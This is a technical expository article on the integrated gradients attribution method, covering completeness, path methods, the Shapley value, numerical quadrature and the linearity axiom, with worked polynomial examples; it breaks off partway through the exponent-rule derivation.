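# Integrated gradients: how linearity, the division of sums among inputs, and continuity justify the method

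## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. The user supplies the network, the input to be explained and a reference input that represents the absence of content. The method divides the difference between the network's outputs for these two inputs among the parts of the input, such as pixels or words. To do this, it adds up derivatives along a path between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) named the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and it is still the most widely used of its kind, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field. Economists had the formula decades earlier as a way to divide a shared cost.

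### Why one derivative is not enough

Integrated gradients treats the network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, the inputs, and returns one number. Most networks return many numbers (an image classifier returns a score for every label), so the user picks one, such as the score for "fireboat". An *attribution* is a list of $n$ scores, one per input, for how much each input contributed to the output $F(x)$ at the actual input $x$.

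Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. A network can't run with a pixel missing, so integrated gradients represents absence with a second input, the *baseline* $x'$. The baseline is a black image for images and a vector of zeros for text. The method divides up $F(x)-F(x')$, the change in output between the baseline and the actual input.

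Derivatives are the natural tool for measuring an input's effect. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when input $i$ moves a little and the others stay fixed. If $F$ is linear, $F(x)=b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n$, the partial derivative is the coefficient $b_i$, and changing input $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ adds exactly $b_i(x_i-x'_i)$ to $F$. Derivatives also take little computation, since one backward pass through a network, as used in training, gives all $n$ of them at a point.

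Multiplying the derivative at $x$ by the change in the input can give a score of zero to an input that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, the input raises the output from 0 to 1, but its score is zero because the derivative at 2 is zero. Much the same happens in a classifier whose output is already close to its maximum, where the derivatives can be close to zero even for inputs that raised the output.

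The scores can also add up to more than the change in the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) consider a firm that spends $a \cdot p \cdot c$ on a foreign good, where $a$ is the amount it buys, $p$ is the price and $c$ is the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These scores total 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The excess of 44.5 is a problem if the firm wants to use the scores to apportion blame between the department that sets the amount and the one that negotiates the price.

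### The formula

Both failures have the same source. The derivative at $x$ describes $F$ near $x$, whereas the change in output built up over the whole distance from $x'$. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivative over that distance, along a straight line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The point inside the derivative is the baseline at $t=0$, the actual input at $t=1$, and a blend of the two in between. For a photograph with a black baseline, the blends are the same photograph at every brightness from black to full. The integral is the average rate of change from the baseline to the input, and multiplying by the factor in front converts that rate into an amount of change in the output.

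For the function that flattens out, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives the correct score of 1. For the firm, the formula gives 8.58 to the amount, 62.33 to the price and 15.08 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

A polynomial with three inputs shows more of what the formula does and is still small enough to check by hand. Writing $y$ for a general point, let

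$$F(y) = 2y_1 + y_1^2y_2 + y_1^2y_2y_3,$$

with actual input $x=(1,2,3)$ and baseline $x'=(0,0,0)$. The three terms are worth 2, 2 and 6 at $x$, so $F(x)=10$, and since $F(x')=0$ there are ten units to divide.

The partial derivative with respect to $y_1$ is $2+2y_1y_2+2y_1y_2y_3$. On the straight line the point is $(t,2t,3t)$, so the derivative becomes $2+4t^2+12t^3$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $2+\tfrac43+3\approx6.333$, which is also the score for $y_1$ because $y_1$ changed by 1. For $y_2$ the derivative on the line is $t^2+3t^3$, the integral is $\tfrac{13}{12}$, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives 2.167. For $y_3$ the derivative is $2t^3$, the integral is $\tfrac12$, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives 1.5. The IG scores are therefore (6.333, 2.167, 1.5), with a total of 10. Multiplying the derivatives at $x$ by the same changes would have given 18, 8 and 6, a total of 32.

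The scores depend on the baseline, and the choice can change them a great deal. With a baseline of $(1,0,0)$, the scores become (0, 5, 3), which add up to the new difference of 8. The function depends on $y_1$ just as strongly as before, but $y_1$ now has the same value in the input and the baseline, so the factor $x_1-x'_1$ is zero and so is the score. Similarly, every completely black pixel in a photograph scores zero against a black baseline, even if its blackness matters a great deal to the label.

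### Completeness

The totals of 1, 86 and 10 came out exactly right, and this holds in general. *Completeness* is the property that the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. To prove it for IG, follow the output along the line by setting $g(t)=F(x'+t(x-x'))$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t)=\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each term of the sum on the right into $\mathrm{IG}_i$. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $F(x)-F(x')$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) cites the line-integral version of the theorem, which also covers curved paths. The argument needs $F$ to have continuous partial derivatives along the line, so functions with kinks, such as ReLU, require more care.

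Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 6.333 means 6.333 of the ten units of output. This matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity, such as the insurance premium in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, and not just to pick the top label. But completeness is easy to satisfy, since an attribution that assigns all ten units to $y_1$ is also complete.

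### Dummy, path methods and the Shapley value

A second basic requirement is *dummy*: an input on which the function does not depend receives zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines a function as not depending on an input if changing that input never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. IG satisfies dummy because the partial derivative with respect to such an input is zero everywhere, which makes the integral zero. For example, a fourth input $y_4$ that appeared nowhere in the polynomial above would receive zero. The black pixel also scores zero, but because of where the baseline is, not because $F$ ignores it.

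Nothing in the proof of completeness depended on the line being straight. Take any reasonably smooth path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ when $t=0$ and ends at $x$ when $t=1$, and give input $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\;\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

This is a *path method*, and IG is the path method for the straight line. Every path method satisfies completeness and dummy, by the same arguments as before, but different paths can give very different scores. Suppose the path first moves $y_1$ from 0 to 1, then $y_2$ from 0 to 2, then $y_3$ from 0 to 3. The output goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, then to 10, so the scores are (2, 2, 6). In the opposite order, moving $y_3$ and $y_2$ leaves the output at 0, because $y_1$ is still zero and multiplies everything. Moving $y_1$ then raises the output from 0 to 10, so the scores are (10, 0, 0).

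One way out of this arbitrariness is to average over all the orders. That gives the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in random order; the Shapley value of an input is the average change in output at the moment when its turn comes. As a formula, write $v(S)$ for the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. Then input $i$ receives

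$$\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The polynomial has six orders, and averaging over them gives (5, 3, 2).

| Scores for the polynomial at (1, 2, 3), baseline 0 | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at $x$ times change | 18 | 8 | 6 | 32 |
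| Switching $y_1$, then $y_2$, then $y_3$ | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Switching $y_3$, then $y_2$, then $y_1$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.333 | 2.167 | 1.5 | 10 |

IG and the Shapley value are more closely related than the table suggests. Sun and Sundararajan describe a connection that comes from dividing each input's change into many tiny pieces and switching on the pieces, rather than whole inputs, in random order. Almost all the resulting routes from $x'$ to $x$ then stay close to the straight line, and for a sufficiently well-behaved function the average attribution over the routes tends to IG.

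Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and actual input (1, 3). IG assigns the whole change to $x_1$, which determines the minimum, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. They concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger arguments against the Shapley value in deep networks are practical. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 inputs, so switching them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, and there are 10,000! orders. The partly switched images may also be unlike anything in the training data. This concern applies to IG too, though less strongly, because a blend of a baseline and an input need not resemble training data.

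### Computing the integral

For a real network nobody can do the integral by hand, so software averages the derivatives at a finite number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal steps and use the right-hand end of each. Ten such steps on the polynomial give scores of 7.17, 2.585 and 1.815, for a total of 11.57. The total is too high because the derivatives grow along the line, so they are largest at the right-hand end of each step. Using the midpoints of the ten steps is much more accurate and gives 6.315, 2.158 and 1.493, for a total of 9.965.

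Completeness lets users detect such errors without knowing the true scores. Two evaluations of $F$ give the correct total, 10, so the first calculation is off by 1.57 and the second by 0.035. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check to all users of the method, and using more steps if the gap is too large. *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for the widely used software library Captum, describes an option that returns the gap, called "convergence delta", along with the scores.

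The check can miss errors in individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the *summed* derivative, the $g'(t)$ of the completeness proof, so errors in separate scores can cancel. For $F=y_1^2-y_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and actual input (1, 1), the true scores are 1 and −1. Ten right-hand steps give 1.1 and −1.1, each off by 0.1, yet the gap is zero. A more careful user also checks whether the individual scores settle as $m$ grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a related method that scores whole routes through a network. Using the values at 512 steps as the reference, it finds that at 64 steps the errors in single contributions are at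 least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

How fast the error shrinks depends on the choice of points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for sums that evaluate the integrand at one end of each step. The bound is the sum over all steps of half the integrand's slope times the squared step length. With equal steps, it falls in proportion to $1/m$. With midpoints, the error can fall in proportion to $1/m^2$ if the function is smooth enough, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes. On the polynomial, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 changes the right-hand total from 11.57 to 10.15 and the midpoint total from 9.965 to 9.9997.

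Gauss–Legendre quadrature is a better rule still, and Captum uses it by default with 50 points. It spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that $m$ points integrate every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$ exactly. The derivatives in the example have degree 3 in $t$, so two points are enough for the exact scores, whereas ten right-hand steps missed the total by 16%. Feng and colleagues designed a model for graph-structured data to use this property. The model contains only linear and quadratic operations, so its output is a polynomial of known degree, and a four-block version needs only eight evaluations for an exact answer.

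Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, and the number of steps they need varies widely. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families of language models and 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap closed more slowly.

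### From telephone bills to neural networks

The formula is older than deep learning. In their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) applied the theory to an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and must charge a large number of small users rates that are fair and cover all costs. The requirement to cover all costs is equivalent to completeness. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey, two pairs of authors (Billera and Heath; Mirman and Tauman) restated the axioms directly for cost functions in 1982, so the prices could be justified without reference to games.

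In cost sharing, the starting point is always zero demand. Sun and Sundararajan allowed any starting point and any function whose change someone might want to explain. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the formula to neural networks.

IG is also used on data other than photographs. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect places where fast solar wind runs into slow wind, which can cause geomagnetic storms. They used IG to find which measurements the detector relies on. Their baseline was the average conditions over roughly the first 20 hours of each six-day record, before the streams meet. With 128 steps, the average gap stayed below 0.01. Proton density accounted for 24.3% of the attribution and magnetic field strength for 21.6%, as physicists would expect. The sideways deflection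 of the wind, which expert catalogues rarely emphasise, also had a consistent share. These percentages come from absolute values, so they measure how strongly the detector responds to a quantity but not in which direction. Density ranks first even though its net score is negative at several moments within the events.

In language models, a good baseline is hard to choose. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a derivative-based score with a version integrated from a baseline of zeros and finds that the integration makes the attributions worse, because part of the line runs through inputs unlike anything in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the mask vector as the baseline for their model, Steerling-8B. The model learns by filling in masked words, so training has made this vector mean "no information at this position". The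 mask seems a better baseline than zeros, although the blends between it and a word still do not occur in training.

Researchers also apply the formula to a network's internal units instead of its inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most work on tracing circuits (the small sets of units behind a particular behaviour) uses IG. In their tests, a method that needs one backward pass beat IG with ten passes in almost all settings. They computed IG with the right-hand rule, so numerical error may explain some of the gap.

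Completeness and dummy hold for every path method, so they give no reason to prefer the straight line to any other path. Three further properties together narrow the choice of method much further. Linearity means that the attribution of $aF+bG$ is $a$ times the attribution of $F$ plus $b$ times the attribution of $G$. A fixed division rule gives each input in a product of powers a share proportional to its exponent, so with a zero baseline $y_1$ gets two thirds of $y_1^2y_2$. Continuity means that functions that approximate $F$ well enough receive nearly the same attributions as $F$.

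## Linearity: the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions

In symbols, linearity requires that

$$A(aF+bG)=a\,A(F)+b\,A(G)$$

for any two functions $F$ and $G$ and any two numbers $a$ and $b$. Here $A(F)$ is the list of scores that the method gives to $F$, and the input $x$ and baseline $x'$ stay the same throughout. The equation combines two demands. *Additivity*, the case $a=b=1$, requires the scores of a sum to be the sums of the scores. *Scaling* requires that multiplying a function by a number multiplies every score by that number.

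*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists additivity and scaling as a single axiom, and additivity nearly implies scaling. Two halves of $F$ add up to $F$, so an additive method must give each half of $F$ half the scores, and the same reasoning works for every fraction. Irrational multipliers such as $\sqrt2$ need a further assumption. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, note that Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, which the original case for IG relied on, assumes only additivity. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall as demand grows and nobody's share of the cost is negative, which is enough to prove scaling for these multipliers too. If $p$ is a fraction slightly below $\sqrt2$, then $(\sqrt2-p)F$ is still a cost that never falls, so its shares are not negative, and the shares of $\sqrt2F$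 are at least $p$ times those of $F$. Fractions slightly above $\sqrt2$ give upper limits in the same way. As the fractions approach $\sqrt2$, both limits approach $\sqrt2$ times the shares of $F$, so the shares of $\sqrt2F$ must equal that value.

IG satisfies the full condition, as a short calculation shows:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{IG}_i(aF+bG)&=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\Big(a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}+b\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}\Big)dt\\&=a\,\mathrm{IG}_i(F)+b\,\mathrm{IG}_i(G).\end{aligned}$$

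The first line holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, and the second because the same is true of integrals. The factor in front depends only on the input and the baseline. The calculation assumes that both functions have these derivatives at almost every point on the line between the baseline and the input.

For the polynomial $2y_1+y_1^2y_2+y_1^2y_2y_3$ at $(1,2,3)$ with a baseline of zero, this means that IG can score the three terms separately:

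| Term | Value | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2y_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_1^2y_2$ | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| $y_1^2y_2y_3$ | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 10 | 6.333 | 2.167 | 1.5 |

The last row agrees with the scores for the whole polynomial.

IG is linear in the function, not in the input, and $F$ itself can be nonlinear. If the input doubles to $(2,4,6)$, the polynomial's scores go from (6.333, 2.167, 1.5) to (62.667, 29.333, 24), far more than double.

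### Ensembles and differences between labels

Sundararajan and colleagues asked for linearity because they wanted attributions to preserve any linear structure inside a network. A typical classifier, for example, computes its *logits*, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, as weighted sums of the units in its last hidden layer, plus a constant. The attribution of a logit is therefore the same weighted sum of the attributions of those units, and the constant contributes nothing. If a pixel scores highly for "fireboat", its score can be divided exactly among those units.

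Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use weighted averages of models as an example. If an ensemble outputs the average of five networks' outputs, its attribution is the average of their five attributions. A pixel's score may therefore be near zero because the pixel has little effect on any of the five networks, or because it raises some of their outputs and lowers others. The separate attributions show which.

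Linearity also helps explain why a classifier gives one label a higher probability than another. In a classifier that uses the standard softmax conversion, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The attribution of this difference is one logit's attribution minus the other's. With 1,000 labels, the 1,000 logit attributions are therefore enough to compute the attribution for any of the 499,500 pairs.

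### Gaussian processes

Linearity is also useful when the model itself is uncertain. A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function $m$ and a covariance function $k(u,v)$ specify the process. The covariance function measures how strongly the values at $u$ and $v$ vary together. Gaussian process regression updates such a process on data. The result is another Gaussian process, whose spread measures the remaining uncertainty about the function.

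Every function that the process might produce has its own attribution, so the attribution is random too. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, prove that under IG the score of each input, as a function of $x$, is itself a Gaussian process. They assume that $m$ has continuous first derivatives and $k$ continuous second derivatives. The mean of the score is the IG score of $m$, and the covariance between the scores at two inputs $x$ and $z$ is

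$$(x_i-x'_i)(z_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2k}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_i}\big(x'+s(x-x'),\,x'+t(z-x')\big)\,dt\,ds.$$

This is because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, and IG uses only derivatives and integrals, which are limits of such sums. Butler and colleagues point out that the argument should extend to other attribution methods that are linear operators.

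To illustrate the theorem, take $F(y)=w_1y_1+w_2y_1y_2$, where the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, $y_1$ scores $w_1+w_2/2$ and $y_2$ scores $w_2/2$. The scores therefore have means of 1.5 and 0.5, with standard deviations of about 0.56 and 0.25. The mean score of $y_2$ is only two standard deviations from zero, which a user could not tell from the mean alone.

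For a model fitted to data, the average prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of covariance functions, one for each training example. By linearity, the average attribution is the attribution of the prior mean plus the sum of the covariance functions' attributions, with the same weights. Butler and colleagues derive it in closed form for the commonly used squared exponential covariance, so the user doesn't have to approximate the integral. The spread of an input's attribution tends to grow with the input's distance from its baseline value, and it is exactly zero when the two are equal. That zero comes from the choice of baseline and doesn't mean that the model has no uncertainty about the input.

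If a function then converts the Gaussian process's value into a probability, the theorem no longer applies, because that function is not linear. Linearity stops being useful at the same step in ordinary classifiers.

### Logits and probabilities

Let $z=y_1+y_1y_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The IG scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so $y_1$ receives 75% of the change and $y_2$ receives 25%. Now let the output be $z^2=y_1^2+2y_1^2y_2+y_1^2y_2^2$. Its scores are 2.833 and 1.167, or 70.8% and 29.2%. Squaring changes the shares even though the inputs are the same and the outputs at any two points here stay in the same order.

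This follows from the chain rule. For an output $h(z)$, IG averages $h'(z)\,\partial z/\partial x_i$ along the line, so the slope of $h$ determines how much each part of the line counts. At the point $(t,t)$, the derivatives of $z$ with respect to $y_1$ and $y_2$ are $1+t$ and $t$, so $y_2$'s share of the growth in $z$ rises from zero at the baseline to one third at the input. Squaring gives more weight to the later part of the line, where $y_2$'s share is larger. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a logit into a probability, flattens out as $z$ grows and so gives more weight to the early part. With the sigmoid, $y_1$ receives 76.6% of the attribution and $y_2$ receives 23.4%.

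Those differences are small, but choosing between the logit and the probability can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the logit is $4y_1+5y_2^3$, again with input $(1,1)$ and baseline zero. The scores for the logit are 4 and 5, so $y_2$ ranks first with 56% of the total. For the probability, $y_1$ ranks first with 77%. Halfway along the line from the baseline to the input, the probability has already reached 0.93, but $y_2$ has added only an eighth of its five units to the logit. The rest is added when the probability is already close to 1 and can barely increase.

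Both answers are valid, since the two outputs are different functions. A user who cares about the probability that a customer sees should probably attribute the probability, and one who wants to compare the evidence for two labels should attribute the logits. If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its attributions for the probability are the average of the members' attributions, but the same is not generally true for the logits. Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities but is awkward to combine with linearity, because $2F$ can leave that range. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn avoid this problem by allowing any real output.

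### Which variants stay linear

The proof of linearity requires only that the path be the same for $F$, $G$ and their sum. Linearity therefore holds for the straight line and for any other path chosen independently of the function. It also holds for an average of the attributions over several such paths, and the Shapley value is one such average.

Some users average IG over many baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these averages are still linear, but that completeness changes slightly, with the scores adding up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. If a user searches for a new neutral baseline for each model, however, the procedure as a whole is no longer linear, even though IG is linear for each baseline.

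Linearity is harder to guarantee when the path depends on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) aims to remove the specks that IG often scatters over irrelevant parts of an image. At each step, its method moves only the inputs with the smallest absolute partial derivatives towards their actual values, in practice a tenth of the pixels at a time. The scores are complete, but the paper leaves additivity for further study.

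An example with two inputs shows that Guided IG is not additive. Let $F=3y_1+y_1y_2$ and $G=5y_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and suppose the method moves one input at a time, starting with the one that has the smaller derivative. For $F$, $y_2$ moves first and changes nothing. Moving $y_1$ then raises $F$ by 4, so the scores are (4, 0). For $G$, the scores are (0, 5) on any path. Additivity would therefore require scores of (4, 5) for $F+G$. But the derivatives of $F+G$ at the baseline are 3 and 5, so $y_1$ moves first and the scores are (3, 6). Adding $G$, which doesn't contain $y_1$, has shifted the whole value of $y_1y_2$ from $y_1$ to $y_2$. IG gives (3.5, 0.5) for $F$, (0, 5) for $G$, and (3.5, 5.5) for $F+G$, so its scores do add.

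Guided IG satisfies scaling, because multiplying $F$ by a non-zero number doesn't change the order of the absolute derivatives. So it is a practical example of scaling without additivity. Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version that returns the path to the straight line at anchor points. In the example, one anchor halfway along reduces the discrepancy from 1 to 0.5, and with more anchors the scores approach those of IG.

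Guided IG gives up linearity to get a cleaner picture, and it improved on IG when Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the scores with regions that people had marked in photographs. On one ImageNet classifier, the agreement rose from 0.655 to 0.712, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a fixed path, which keeps the method linear, can bring similar gains. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds its path from the difference between the input image and the baseline. A singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple patterns of decreasing size. The path adds the large patterns first and the small ones later, on a schedule that depends on their sizes and on one setting, which the experiments keep at 0.4.

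This construction doesn't use the model, so Spectral IG is linear, although Kim and colleagues don't list linearity among the properties they discuss. Tuning the setting separately for each model would break linearity. They measured how much the classifier's confidence depends on the highest-scoring pixels by adding those pixels first in one test and deleting them first in another. On ImageNet with the InceptionV3 network, the difference between the two results was 0.378 for Spectral IG, 0.303 for Guided IG and 0.192 for IG. Spectral IG did not score highest on every dataset and network, but these results give little reason to think that a good path must depend on the model.

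The other path methods in their comparison can be sorted by the same test:

| Method | What determines the path | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Input and baseline | Yes |
| Blur IG | Blurred versions of the input | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Patterns in input minus baseline | Yes |
| Enhanced IG, Manifold IG | A separately trained image generator | Yes, if the generator stays the same |
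| Guided IG | The model's smallest derivatives | No |
| IG² | The model's steepest derivatives | Generally not |
| Adversarial gradient integration | Inputs that fool the model | Generally not |

Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, and the resulting scores are still exactly linear, apart from rounding, if every function uses the same points and weights. For example, ten right-hand steps give (2, 0, 0), (1.54, 0.77, 0) and (3.63, 1.815, 1.815) for the polynomial's three terms, which add up to the (7.17, 2.585, 1.815) that the same steps give for the whole polynomial. Completeness is only approximate here, and its errors add up across terms just as the scores do. If the software instead adds steps until the gap in completeness is small enough, different functions get different numbers of steps, and linearity becomes approximate too.

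Processing the scores afterwards can also break linearity. Absolute values are not additive, since scores of 2 and −2 sum to 0 but their absolute values sum to 4. Someone who wants to average several models should therefore average the signed scores first and take absolute values or percentages at the end.

### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

Additivity came to attribution from Shapley's theory of games, where it already had critics. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the sum of two games doesn't mean much. They cite the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as Shapley's other axioms. Other methods satisfy those other axioms, so the Shapley value is unique only if additivity is also required.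 Kumar and colleagues criticize the Shapley value, but their objection applies to IG too, because several proofs that IG is unique use linearity in a similar way.

Kumar and colleagues also make a concession that seems to me to count for more than they allow.

One possible rule assigns zero to inputs the model ignores and splits the change in output equally among the others. It is complete, satisfies the dummy axiom and treats interchangeable inputs alike, but it is not additive. For $100y_1+y_2$ at $(1,1)$ it assigns 50.5 to each input, which is useless as an explanation. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores on additive models, but object to extending it to models in which inputs interact.

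Their example of such a model is a product of independent inputs that average zero. The Shapley value splits the output equally, even if one input is far larger than the rest. IG with a baseline of zero does the same, giving 50 each for $y_1y_2$ at $(1,100)$. The equal split follows from equal treatment and completeness, without additivity, because the product is zero until every input has its actual value, which makes the inputs interchangeable as players in the game.

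Some criticism of "additivity" is about completeness, the property that the scores add up to a total, rather than linearity. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive in this sense when inputs interact, and lists linearity as a separate axiom. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects that users of the Shapley value rarely check its axioms, including linearity, and that the axioms are hard to test. IG's linearity doesn't need to be checked on each model, because it is proved for every model for which the scores exist, but whether an explanation should be linear needs a separate argument.

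Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical objection in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They judge a ranking of players by adding the players in that order and summing the value of the group after each addition. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible. It is 4, 3, 2, 1 in the first game and 1, 2, 3, 4 in the second. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of all 24 orders, with a total of −30 compared with 0 for the best.

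Li and colleagues trace the problem to the large set of games whose Shapley values are all zero. Adding one of these games to another leaves every score unchanged but can change which ranking is best. The same weakness underlies a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that limits what complete and linear methods can reveal. IG also has this weakness. At $y_1=1$ with baseline zero, adding any multiple of $y_1-y_1^2$ to a function leaves its IG scores unchanged.

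The objection is sound, but much of it applies to nonlinear methods too. A game with four players consists of 16 numbers, so any practical method that reduces them to four scores will give many different games the same scores. Linearity makes the loss more systematic, because a change that doesn't affect the scores of one game doesn't affect the scores of any game. Li and colleagues propose alternatives that fit the closest additive approximation to a game, and these give up completeness as well as linearity. Their experiments suggest that the alternatives produce better rankings, so the trade may be a good one for someone who only needs a ranking.

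Sums have concrete meanings in neural networks, which answers the objection that they are meaningless. An ensemble is a sum of trained models, a logit is a sum over hidden units, and a comparison of two labels is a difference between outputs the network computes. If an ensemble's attribution were not the average of its members' attributions, a user would have to explain the discrepancy, and the Guided IG example shows how arbitrary it can be.

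Axioms can also lead to an additive method without assuming additivity. Peyton Young's axioms for the Shapley value use *strong monotonicity* instead. This requires that if switching on an input adds at least as much in one game as in another, whatever other inputs are on, its score must be at least as high in the first game. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition along with completeness and equal treatment of interchangeable inputs, and it is additive. Sundararajan and Najmi show that equal treatment is necessary for this result. For $y_1y_2y_3$ with every input at 1, a method can give the whole output to $y_3$ and still satisfy the other conditions.

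These replies are strongest when someone might want to explain each part of the sum. But the axiom covers every way of splitting a function, and the proofs that use it to derive IG split the function into monomials such as $y_1^2y_2$. Nobody asks for an explanation of one monomial of a network. For monomials, the case for the scores depends on whether IG divides each one sensibly among its inputs.

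## How one term of a sum is divided among its inputs

By linearity, an input's score for a polynomial is the sum of its scores for the terms, but linearity doesn't determine how to divide a term among its inputs. For example, with a zero baseline, the term $y_1^2y_2y_3$ equals 6 at $(1,2,3)$. IG assigns 3 of the 6 to $y_1$ and the Shapley value assigns it 2, although both methods are linear and complete.

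### The exponent rule

A monomial is a product of powers of the inputs' distances from the baseline:

$$M(y)=(y_1-x'_1)^{m_1}(y_2-x'_2)^{m_2}\cdots(y_n-x'_n)^{m_n}.$$

The exponents are whole numbers, and an input with exponent zero doesn't appear in the product. Let $|m|$ be the sum of the exponents and $d_i=x_i-x'_i$ the change in input $i$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the IG scores of $M$ in a few lines. On the straight line, the distance of input $i$ from its baseline value is $t\,d_i$. Differentiating with respect to $y_i$ brings down a factor $m_i$ and lowers that input's exponent by one, so

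$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_i}=m_i\,t^{|m|-1}\,d_i^{\,m_i-1}\prod_{j\neq i}d_j^{\,m_j}.$$

Each of the remaining $|m|-1$ factors contributes one $t$. IG multiplies the derivative by $d_i$, which puts back the missing factor and turns the product of the changes into $M(x)$. What remains is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(M)=m_i\,M(x)\int_0^1t^{|m|-1}\,dt=\frac{m_i}{|m|}\,M(x).$$

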